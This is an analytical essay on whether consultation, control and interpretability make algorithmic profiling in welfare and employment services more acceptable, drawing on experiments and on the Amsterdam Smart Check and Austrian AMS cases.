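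This is only partly good news for interpretable models. They make it easier to give a true explanation, but an agency that only publishes its model's curves has made the model accessible without explaining it. An explanation also may not need to be true to gain the public's trust. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), people trusted police recommendations more after any form of explanation, perhaps because they saw that the government had made an effort. If so, the Swedish letters, with their unreliable lists of factors, might reassure people about as well as accurate ones would. Accuracy would then matter mainly to people who try to use the explanation to correct a mistake.

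### A welfare office that nobody can question

Only one of these experiments, from Britain, describes an automated welfare system in detail. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), about 1,200 people read one description each of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, each randomly chosen from five versions. In the first welfare version, officials process claims by hand, which takes four to six weeks and sometimes goes wrong. In the second, AI processes them in days, with fewer improper payments and lower costs.

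The other three versions repeat these benefits, but each adds a different problem. In one, the agency has laid off so many officials that it can't manage without the AI. In another, officials approve most AI decisions without real review, and the AI also handles the first appeal. In the last, not even the agency knows which criteria the AI uses, and people get rejection letters with generic reasons.

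After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that people were losing control over its decisions.

| Welfare system described | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials process claims | 2.97 | 4.24 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.64 | 4.47 |
| AI, agency dependent on it | 2.73 | 5.44 |
| AI, decisions hard to contest | 2.77 | 5.38 |
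| AI, nobody knows the criteria | 2.57 | 5.58 |

The benefits alone raised trust by two-thirds of a point. Opacity more than cancelled this gain, leaving trust 0.4 points below the level for human officials. The public therefore seems to care about more than results, since the opaque system was described as just as fast and cheap as the one people trusted more.

Wuttke and colleagues write that the negative effects hold in all three policy areas, which is right for the sense of lost control. In the welfare case, however, only the opaque system was clearly trusted less than human officials, and the differences for the other two systems could be due to chance. All three systems were still trusted much less than the AI described only by its benefits.

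The experiment described the problems in far stronger terms than a line in a conjoint table. The opaque version included accusations of discrimination against single parents and minorities, and a developer who refused to disclose anything. Respondents may have reacted to these details as much as to the opacity. The experiment also had no version in which the agency published its model, explained its decisions well or consulted claimants. It shows that people dislike a system nobody can examine or challenge, but the opposite features wouldn't necessarily raise trust by as much as these lowered it.

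### Do people care mainly about results?

The small effect of consultation may mean that people want public services to work and care much less about who helped design them. The German detection rates and the British accuracy figures support this interpretation, as does the finding that people could still prefer a mostly secret algorithm, designed without consultation, to no algorithm.

If people care mainly about results, however, claimants should respond differently from the general public, because the result that matters to them is what happens to their own claim. Consultation would then lower their resistance only if it changed how the tool affected them, for example by reducing wrongful investigations, and telling them that it had taken place would achieve very little.

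The other reading is that a phrase in a table tells respondents too little to count as participation. They learned that "stakeholders" had given an opinion or their consent, but not what these people said or whether anything changed as a result. That could explain why respondents valued an opinion and a veto equally, since the difference only matters when somebody wants to refuse. Respondents may simply have noted that the algorithm had some safeguard, which would also explain why independent testing did no better than internal knowledge.

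The brevity of the description can't be the whole explanation, because a single line about appeals or accuracy was enough to change people's choices. It may matter that respondents could easily imagine using an appeal themselves, whereas consultation involved other people. Most jobseekers would be in the same position, since they would only hear that others had attended a workshop.

The second reading therefore implies that the few who take part should react very differently from everyone else. They can see whether the agency listened, so their reaction, whether favourable or unfavourable, should be stronger than the surveys suggest. Procedural justice theory also implies that they should care more about the process when the outcome is bad, and Pascal König and colleagues acknowledge that people harmed by an algorithm may value transparency and accountability more than their respondents did.

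Researchers could distinguish the two readings by comparing jobseekers whom the same tool refused a training place, some of whom had helped design it. If only results matter, those who helped should be as dissatisfied as the rest. If real participation matters, they should be less dissatisfied than the rest when the agency adopted some of their suggestions, and possibly more dissatisfied when it ignored all of them.

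## Does having a say make people more willing to accept an algorithm?

Respondents in the conjoint experiments only read about other people's involvement. Researchers have also studied people who influence an algorithm themselves, mostly in laboratory and online experiments where participants can change a forecast or help build the model behind it.

People can have control over the result or over the process. With control over the result, they can change what the model produces in a particular case, as a caseworker does by overriding a score. With control over the process, they help decide how the model works, for instance by choosing its data or variables. Control over the result is a form of participation in use, and control over the process is a form of participation in design. (Thibaut and Walker meant something else by "process control", namely the chance to put one's own case to whoever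 decides.)

### Moving a forecast by a few points

Most of the evidence on control over the result comes from people guessing exam scores. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to estimate the percentile rank of 20 high-school students in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model's estimates, but they knew these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

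Most participants had to choose between the model and their own judgement before they started. When they could not change the model's estimates, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could move each estimate by up to 10 percentiles.

In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, the researchers varied how far participants could adjust the model's estimates. When participants could make no adjustment, 47% chose the model. That rose to 71% when they could adjust by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. Participants seem to have wanted some influence without caring much how large it was, since a change of two percentiles barely corrects a model that is typically off by 17.5.

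This preference also applied to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment with about 2,000 participants, the option to adjust estimates by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's estimates from 21% to 41%. People may dislike committing to any forecast they know is imperfect. If caseworkers feel the same way, they might resent a binding recommendation from a senior colleague as well as one from a computer.

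People often lose confidence in a model once they have seen it make mistakes, so Dietvorst and colleagues also ran an experiment in two rounds. All 818 participants worked with the model in the first round, but only half could adjust its estimates. Those who could were more satisfied with the method. Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and picked a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the estimates, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of the others. Part of this difference may be because the others had made no estimates of their own and so had not seen their own mistakes.

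Letting people change an algorithm's estimates can reduce accuracy, depending on how much they can change them. In the second round, participants who could adjust the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the estimates unchanged (18.2). Those who could change the estimates freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgement by 24.5. The comparison is imperfect because participants had chosen their method, but it suggests that a tight limit on changes preserves accuracy.

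A tight limit on adjustments would cause problems in an employment office, where the caseworker may know something important that isn't in the model's data. If a client has a job offer that isn't on file, the risk score should fall by far more than two points. In the earlier invented example, the jobseeker's risk was 36% and the agency flagged everyone above 30%, so lowering the score by two or even five points would not have changed the decision. An agency could therefore make its staff happier by giving them control that almost never affects a client.

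### Control and a readable model together

Räz's proposal combines an interpretable model with some influence over its use. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this combination, though on bicycle rentals. In the study, 280 people predicted how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour from six variables, such as temperature and time of day. The model added up one curve per variable, like an explainable boosting machine without the pair terms. Its average error was 80 bikes, and average demand was 190.

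Half the participants saw the curves, and the others learned nothing about how the model worked. The researchers also varied participants' control over the predictions. Some could not change them, some could move them by up to 50 bikes, and some could change them freely. The first two of these groups, 180 people in all, had to decide whether to use the model.

| | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
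| Could not adjust its predictions | 51.1% |
| Could adjust them by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% |
| Did not see the curves | 60.2% |
| Saw the curves | 63.9% |

Again, the option to adjust made a large difference, confirming the earlier finding with a new task and a new model. The curves made little difference, and the gap of under four points could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, but this difference was not significant either. There was no sign that the curves helped people make better use of the option to adjust.

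The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of transparency. By a standard calculation, the curves could have changed the share who chose the model by anything from a drop of 11 percentage points to a rise of 18. Participants also saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody explained any individual prediction to them. A caseworker who goes through the main terms of a score with a client explains much more. Still, if understanding a model strongly affected acceptance, some sign of it should have appeared in a task as intuitive as guessing whether people cycle in the rain.

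Some evidence supports combining people's predictions with a model's. Of the 280 participants, 68 predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those could see its predictions. In the German employment study, combining the model's forecast with the jobseekers' own worked slightly better than using the model alone.

### Helping to build the model

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared the two kinds of control directly in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*. They first repeated the test of control over the result with participants from two online platforms. This only partly confirmed the earlier findings, so the effect may be less dependable than the bicycle study suggests.

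People given control over the process were less averse to using the resulting model if they could choose which algorithm to train, but not if they could change its input variables. Control over both the process and the result worked no better than control over either one alone.

This is awkward for participatory design. Jobseekers probably have useful opinions about inputs, such as whether the model should consider that someone is caring for a sick parent, but very few could say whether a random forest suits the data better than logistic regression. If people respond more to the choice they understand less, they may be responding to being given a choice at all. But participants in an online experiment have little reason to care which variables a model uses. A jobseeker who persuades an agency to drop gender from its model has achieved something and might react differently.

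Research on business forecasting is more favourable to control over the process. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier studies in which users who could choose the model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. These users were often good at avoiding the worst models, though they did not always pick the best one.

In a field experiment published in 2021, the economist Kohei Kawaguchi gave workers at a drinks vending machine company an algorithm's advice on which products to stock. The workers were more willing to follow the advice when the algorithm took their own forecasts into account. An employment agency could similarly include a jobseeker's or caseworker's estimate in the profile. But the vending machine workers were using the algorithm to do their job, while a jobseeker is the person it assesses.

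*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes the most thorough attempt to let affected people build an algorithm. It took place at an American food charity that passes donations on to organisations that feed people in need. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations were shown pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get a donation. Software used each person's choices to build a model of their priorities. For each new donation, the software counted each model's output as a vote on where the donation should go.

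Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs and came to see the allocation procedure as fairer. They also learned more about how algorithms work. This method is much closer to sharing a decision than any of the workshops with jobseekers, because participants' answers determined the rule. It also doesn't require participants to read a model. An agency could ask jobseekers which of two people should get the last place on a training course, and use their answers to set its priorities.

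However, only a small group took part, and they had chosen to support a charity or receive food from it. None of them risked a sanction or an investigation. The study also can't show how the charity's other donors and recipients would react to a rule that someone else built.

### Control compared with a better outcome

People may want control mainly because they expect it to improve the outcome. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) varied control and outcome separately in three experiments with about 210 people each. Participants stated their preference between an algorithm and a human expert. Each option either did or did not leave them the final say, and offered either a large or a small benefit.

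The table shows how far, on a seven-point scale, people's preference moved towards the algorithm when it offered the larger benefit or the final say.

| Decision | Larger benefit | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment, with a return of 21% instead of 3% | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Investment of £1 supplied by the researchers, with the same returns | +2.0 | No clear effect |
| Imagined dating service, with matches 95% accurate instead of 75% | +1.3 | +1.7 |

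When money was involved, people cared much more about the return than about having the final say. In dating, they cared slightly more about the final say. Schaap and Bosse suggest that success is harder to define in dating, and that choosing a partner is more closely tied to a person's identity.

The comparison between benefits and control also depends on the amounts the researchers chose. A return of 21% is seven times one of 3%, and a smaller gap might have made control look more important. In the experiment with real money, the final say only allowed people to cancel an investment they expected to be profitable, which probably explains why they didn't value it much.

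An earlier study of more than 1,000 people by the same group, summarised in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023), found that both factors mattered. Participants who could see which shares the algorithm had chosen before it invested their money were more likely to accept it than those who could not.

Statistical profiling resembles investing in that jobseekers care about money and getting a job, and it resembles dating in that many believe their circumstances are unusual, like the Dutch benefit recipient who said that no "persona" fitted them. The dating result suggests that such people would value the final say. But giving it to them would in effect make profiling voluntary, and few agencies are likely to allow that when the score determines who is investigated or who gets a scarce training place.

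### Passing or failing matters more than who built it

In most of these experiments, the algorithm predicted something about students, bikes or shares. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied people who believed that an algorithm had judged them. In early 2019 they recruited 590 workers on Mechanical Turk, and they analysed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who would get its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted their ID and was told that they had passed or failed. The researchers explained at the end that the result was random.

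Before getting their result, workers read a description of the algorithm. The researchers varied how much the organisation published about it, who had built it, whether it used machine learning or rules written by experts, and whether staff considered each case afterwards. They also showed its error rates for different groups. In one version these were nearly equal. In another, the algorithm made errors for 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, and its error rates also differed by age and race.

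Failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by about one point on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered them by only 0.4 points. No feature of how the organisation had developed and used the algorithm had a clear overall effect, and together these features explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

Workers judged unequal error rates more harshly when the organisation published details of the algorithm, which is the opposite of what an agency would hope for. They were also harsher when an outside company had built the algorithm.

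None of the descriptions said that workers like the participants had helped build the algorithm. The most inclusive one added other staff to a team of computer scientists. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of taking part, but it does show that an unfavourable result can outweigh most of what people know about the procedure. Measuring the effect of participation on jobseekers requires comparing people who got the same result. If an agency consulted its clients in the same year as it doubled the number of training places, complaints would probably fall even if the consultation had no effect.

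### When taking part makes people more critical

In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) simulated people's participation in the adoption of an algorithm, using the Austrian employment service's profiling model, which never went live. They recruited 43 people with no expertise in AI; 31 worked in eight groups and 12 worked alone. Two of the groups consisted of jobseekers. Other groups included job counsellors, trainers and retired volunteers.

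Everyone read a mock newspaper article about the model and voted on whether the agency should introduce it. They could then consult 36 cards, each answering one question about the model's data, calculations, use or political background. They used the cards to work out what would happen to a fictional jobseeker, and the groups discussed the model and made a joint decision. At the end, everyone voted again individually.

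Seven of the eight groups rejected the model. The number of individual votes in favour fell only from 14 at the start to 13 at the end (counted from the published table), but 13 people changed their minds, seven turning against the model and six in favour of it. Learning about the model and discussing it therefore considerably affected what people thought, without making them more favourable overall.

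A readable model can increase opposition, as it did in one group. The Austrian model is a logistic regression, so the cards could list how much each characteristic counted. A social counsellor who had first voted in favour noticed that the model favoured men and that caring duties counted only against women. "As much as I like the idea, I don't like the parameters," the counsellor said. All three group members who had supported the model ended up voting against it.

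The counsellor understood the model and objected to something it really did, which is a better basis for an opinion than the newspaper article. The objection would be a failure for an agency that wants less resistance, but an agency that took it seriously could change the weights, or drop the model before it affected anyone.

The discussion also moved some people in favour, though not always for good reasons. In a group of retired volunteers, three members switched from no to yes. They had paid little attention to how the model worked. One said they had agreed only to reach a common solution and had not changed their mind. Another thought such systems were inevitable.

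The group decisions could also hide what most members thought. The joint decision in one jobseeker group was no, but three of its five members voted yes in the anonymous ballot that followed.

Both jobseeker groups struggled with the material. Some members gave up, and one said they were too stupid for the task. Nobody in either group got more than two of the four questions about the fictional jobseeker right, while people who worked alone got about three right on average. Most of those who worked alone had a university degree, so the difference doesn't show that jobseekers would do better by themselves. Schmude and colleagues recommend designing explanations together with the people the system assesses. Otherwise, the people most affected by a model may have the least influence on a discussion about it, even when the model is technically interpretable.

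### From volunteers to people who depend on the agency

In the experiments on adjusting forecasts, participants were in the position of a caseworker, deciding whether to use a model's prediction about somebody else. The high-school students whose scores they estimated had no say, so the results are better evidence about caseworkers than about jobseekers.

Even for staff, the laboratory differs from the office, because participants earned more for accurate forecasts and so shared the goal the model was designed for. Many Swiss caseworkers in the 2005 trial had other goals, and being free to depart from the software's advice did not make them follow it. The laboratory experiments also compared some control with none, whereas caseworkers in most agencies can already overrule the score, at least officially. Giving them more control would therefore help mainly where the tool is binding or where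 overruling it takes too much effort.

Jobseekers could hardly have the same kind of control over their own scores. If they could change their risk score by 10 points, those who wanted a training place would raise it and those who feared extra appointments would lower it, whatever they thought of the prediction. In a fraud model, everyone would lower it. People could more realistically correct the data, add information, ask a caseworker to reconsider, or appeal. None of the experiments on adjusting forecasts tested these options.

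The laboratory participants also had less to lose by refusing than claimants do. Someone who rejected the model used their own judgement and might have lost a few dollars, whereas a Polish jobseeker who refused to be profiled lost public healthcare. The share of people who choose a model is a reasonable measure of acceptance when they have a real alternative, but claimants may go along with a profiling tool only because they need the money. Researchers would have to look at things like appeals, missed appointments and withheld information to find out whether participation had lowered claimants' resistance.

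Jobseekers have more at stake than the participants in these experiments, which could make control either more or less effective. A jobseeker who gets a wrong entry corrected, and a training place as a result, gains far more than a participant who improves a forecast about bikes. But most of the experiments lasted a single short session, while jobseekers deal with the agency for months, which gives them time to discover that their influence has little effect. An adjustment of two percentiles might lose its appeal once people noticed how rarely it changed a decision, as having a say did for the children in Folger's experiment.

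None of these studies measured resistance among claimants who had helped shape a tool that an agency then used on them. Lee and colleagues gave people real influence over an allocation rule, but they were partners of a charity. Schmude and colleagues had jobseekers vote on a model, but the agency had already put it on hold, and the votes had no effect on it.

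## What happened to real systems, with and without consultation?

Amsterdam came closest to a real test of Räz's proposal. The city built a tool for screening benefit applications with the kind of model Räz prefers, presented it to a council representing benefit recipients, and changed it in response to their objections, but the council still told the city to stop. Austria's employment service also chose a model that people could read, but jobseekers had no known part in designing it, and a regulator blocked it before its national launch.

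### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for social assistance and passes suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

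Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who are overpaid must repay the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

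Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, income, housing situation, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnic background. It flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the case needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

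The developers trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that this was a weakness. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The label also depended on investigators' judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices. Any prejudice it learned would appear in a readable curve and look just like a real pattern.

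### What the Participation Council said

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. In late 2021, the Smart Check team presented the tool's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis to the council and answered questions. The council thus participated in the tool's design at the level of consultation.

The council's members were suspicious from the start. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. They were still unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the experiment.

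According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of fraud risk. It also thought the city was processing far too much personal data to catch very few people, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. More generally, it objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

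The developers removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, then carried on. They could address objections to particular variables, but only the city's leaders could act on the objection that the tool wasn't worth having. The council stopped engaging with the project.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the whole council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefit system and too afraid of another scandal. He may be partly right, since the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused parents, was still recent. But van der Vliet's question was sensible, and the best possible answer for an honest applicant was that nothing would happen.

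The council's members understood the tool well enough to name the variables they disliked, and the city believes that its explanations made this possible. So participation worked roughly as Räz hoped, but it didn't lower the members' resistance. The interpretable model may not have contributed much either, because the council could have objected to year of birth in a black box if it had a list of the variables.

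Elected politicians had even less say at this stage. The city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to begin the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked, which would put the council on one of the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder.

### Bias before and after the correction

In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's advice, the city's analysts found that the original model was biased against migrants and men. The size of the bias, and even which group it hurt, depended on the measure. The table uses Lighthouse Reports' figures for that model.

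| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged wrongly, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged wrongly, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged wrongly, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

(The shares flagged are far above 7%, probably because the test cases came from earlier investigations.)

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse in the first three rows and Dutch applicants worse in the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When two groups differ in how many cases really need investigating, improving one of these measures tends to make another worse.

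The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations. Benefit recipients might well have had views on that choice, but their council withdrew before these results came in.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Applicants with a Western nationality counted for more if their application had needed investigating and for less if it hadn't. For applicants with a non-Western nationality it was the other way round. The model therefore learned a weaker link between problems and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants. It had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones, and the change nearly closed this gap. In internal tests the corrected model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

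Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, was not convinced. A model that was fair to migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and such biases would be hard to detect. Lighthouse Reports found a bias that the city had missed. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents before the correction, and the correction widened that gap.

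Nobody could have found these biases just by reading the model's curves, since neither gender nor nationality was among its 15 variables. The city and the journalists found them by comparing error rates between groups, which would have worked equally well on a black-box model. The journalists did need the city's cooperation. The city gave them its code and documents as soon as they asked, then ran their tests on applicants' records that it couldn't legally share.

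The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's bias.

### What the pilot found

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying cases that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold was too low, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have fixed the excess flagging by raising the threshold, but the bias was harder to explain.

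The city gives a more favourable account. It says that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

On performance, the two accounts can't both be right. The journalists' version is more credible, because it rests on detailed results that the city calculated for them, and they have published their code and the aggregated data. (They do warn that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.)

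The accounts of bias may be compatible, because the pilot was so small that the same result could be described as "biased" or "inconclusive". Suppose the model flagged 200 people, half of them wrongly, and equal numbers of men and women had applied. A 22% gap would then mean that 55 women and 45 men were wrongly flagged. Even a perfectly fair model would produce a gap at least that large by chance more than a third of the time.

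### Who ended Smart Check?

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop using the algorithm, because it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The stated reason was that the city could not be certain of meeting its condition of preventing unintended discrimination. City councillors discussed the evaluation in early 2024, asked for an extra technical session, and agreed on 17 April to abandon the project. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

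The Participation Council clearly got some variables removed, but it did not achieve its main aim, since the city went ahead with the pilot a year after the council had advised it to stop. The project ended after the disappointing results, though they may not have been the only reason.

But the results alone didn't have to end Smart Check. De Koning wanted another twelve months to improve it, which would have been a normal response to a badly chosen threshold and an unclear bias test. A political demand for certainty ruled this out, and no pilot with 1,600 applications could have met that demand. Groot Wassink told the city council that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have objected. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes officials ending the project as political pressure grew.

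Most likely, the critics and earlier scandals set a very high standard, and Smart Check didn't meet it in the pilot. If there had been no organised critics, the city might have responded to the same results by running a second pilot. It is harder to tell how much of the pressure came from the Participation Council. The city says citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development and that the politicians shared the council's concerns, but after the childcare benefits scandal the politicians might have had those concerns anyway.

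The discrimination continued after the city stopped using the tool. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which it had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Van der Vliet wasn't surprised to hear that the old process discriminated too, and said the council had always maintained this.

The city also abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) reserves at least six of up to twelve seats on the new advisory council for clients or their representatives. However, rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) exclude former members of the old council, so the city can't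 appoint the recipients who know most about assessing an algorithm.

### Austria's three groups

The Austrian employment service (AMS) began developing its profiling tool in 2016, started testing it in autumn 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from January 2021. The tool was a logistic regression that estimated a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten characteristics: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. It did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

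The AMS wanted to use the result to sort people into groups with high, medium and low chances. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, notes that most support was to go to the medium group, but advisers would still decide who got expensive training courses.

Jobseekers would have had some say in how advisers used the tool, because advisers had to discuss the result with them and record any disagreement in their written support plan. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, also lists an ombuds office and training that told advisers to treat the score as a second opinion. Scott and colleagues still count Austria among the countries that denied jobseekers the right to question or appeal their profile. Recording a disagreement is much weaker than an appeal, because nobody has to decide whether the jobseeker is right.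 Scott and colleagues also cite Allhutter and colleagues' warning that a "second opinion" can easily become the first one when a counselling session lasts ten minutes, as it did in some places.

The supreme court's description of how the AMS developed the tool doesn't mention any role for jobseekers, which is typical of such tools.

### Did publishing the weights feed the opposition?

Outsiders could read the model's weights well before the planned launch. The weights included deductions for women and for women's caring duties, and these deductions turned the social counsellor in Schmude and colleagues' experiment against the model.

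Defenders of such a model can reply that it only measures how employers treat women, and that hiding the disadvantage would not remove it. The deduction might also have got a woman more help if it moved her from the high to the medium group, but it could have lost her the chance of an expensive course if it moved her from medium to low.

Discrimination law was poorly suited to settling this. Fröhlich and Spiecker (2019) explain in the German legal article *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren* that bans on discrimination apply to disadvantageous treatment. A jobseeker can challenge a decision based on the algorithm's finding, but not the finding itself, even if the decision depends mainly on it. A woman could therefore not have sued over a negative coefficient for women in a published formula.

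Publishing the weights almost certainly sharpened the criticism by giving people a specific injustice to point to. Civil rights organisations protested, and Allhutter and Mager (2021), in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit*, mention these protests and the regulator's intervention as the background to the court case. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, complained years later that public prejudgement had shown hostility to technology and undermined trust in institutions.

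But disclosure doesn't explain why the tool never launched. The regulator based its order on the lack of a legal basis and on how advisers might use the score, neither of which depended on the weights. A tool with secret weights would have had the same legal problems, as did Poland's points system, which the agency had kept secret. Hiding the formula may spare an agency some embarrassing headlines, but it doesn't protect the agency in court.

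### Five years in court

The main documents on the litigation are the supreme court's judgment, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), and Eurofound's summary of the latest ruling, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned the tool from January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then |
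| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Overturned that ruling, so the lower court had to look at the case again |
| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban again |

The data protection authority argued that Austrian law gave the AMS general tasks but did not authorise it to profile people. It also argued that the profiling breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The AMS replied that its advisers made the decisions. The authority answered that only internal guidelines required this, and that some advisers might adopt the score without questioning it.

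In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court accepted the AMS's argument. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it relies on it heavily. Two weeks later the Austrian supreme court applied the same reasoning to the AMS. It held that an adviser's right to make the final decision was not enough to make the tool lawful, because the score might still in effect determine a jobseeker's group. The lower court hadn't established how advisers would use the score.

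Whether advisers remain in charge depends on how they behave, which formal rules predict badly. In 2025 the lower court in Austria nevertheless decided that advisers there did remain in charge. It found that they were trained, could correct the score, and always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing the jobseeker's chances, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Polish caseworkers could also correct the computer's result, but they hardly ever did. Austrian advisers might have behaved differently, but the court couldn't check because they never used the tool nationwide.

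The data protection authority could still file an extraordinary appeal after the 2025 ruling, but it would have little practical effect. The AMS had already been forced to delete everything connected with the tool in autumn 2020, which Kopf said cost it almost all of its roughly €2.5 million investment, and it doesn't plan to revive the tool. Kopf added that the service would probably use AI today instead of regression, so a later Austrian tool could well be harder to interpret.

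The Dutch data protection authority has taken a more permissive view of selecting people for checks. According to a parliamentary document in Officiële Bekendmakingen, it concluded that such selection needs no specific law if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. Smart Check's chain of three employees would presumably have met that condition on paper, but the chain alone would not show how carefully the first employee reviewed each flag.

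European law now gives people several rights in such cases, but no say in whether an agency adopts a tool. Under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, a person subject to a fully automated decision can obtain meaningful information about the logic involved. Where the law permits such decisions, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. After the SCHUFA ruling, these rights can apply even when a caseworker formally decides. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. It also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at work. Both provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest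 for uses such as these.

### A Dutch tool that has lasted

The Netherlands has also had a profiling tool that lasted. The employment service introduced the Work Profiler nationwide in 2015 because budget cuts meant it could no longer offer everyone face-to-face counselling. It has updated the tool several times. The Work Profiler predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within 12 months. It combines facts such as age and knowledge of Dutch with jobseekers' own answers about how they look for work and how physically and mentally able to work they feel.

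Counsellors can talk through the risk factors with the client, and the result mostly determines who gets an early interview. The OECD's advice to Bulgaria still lists the Netherlands as a user of statistical profiling.

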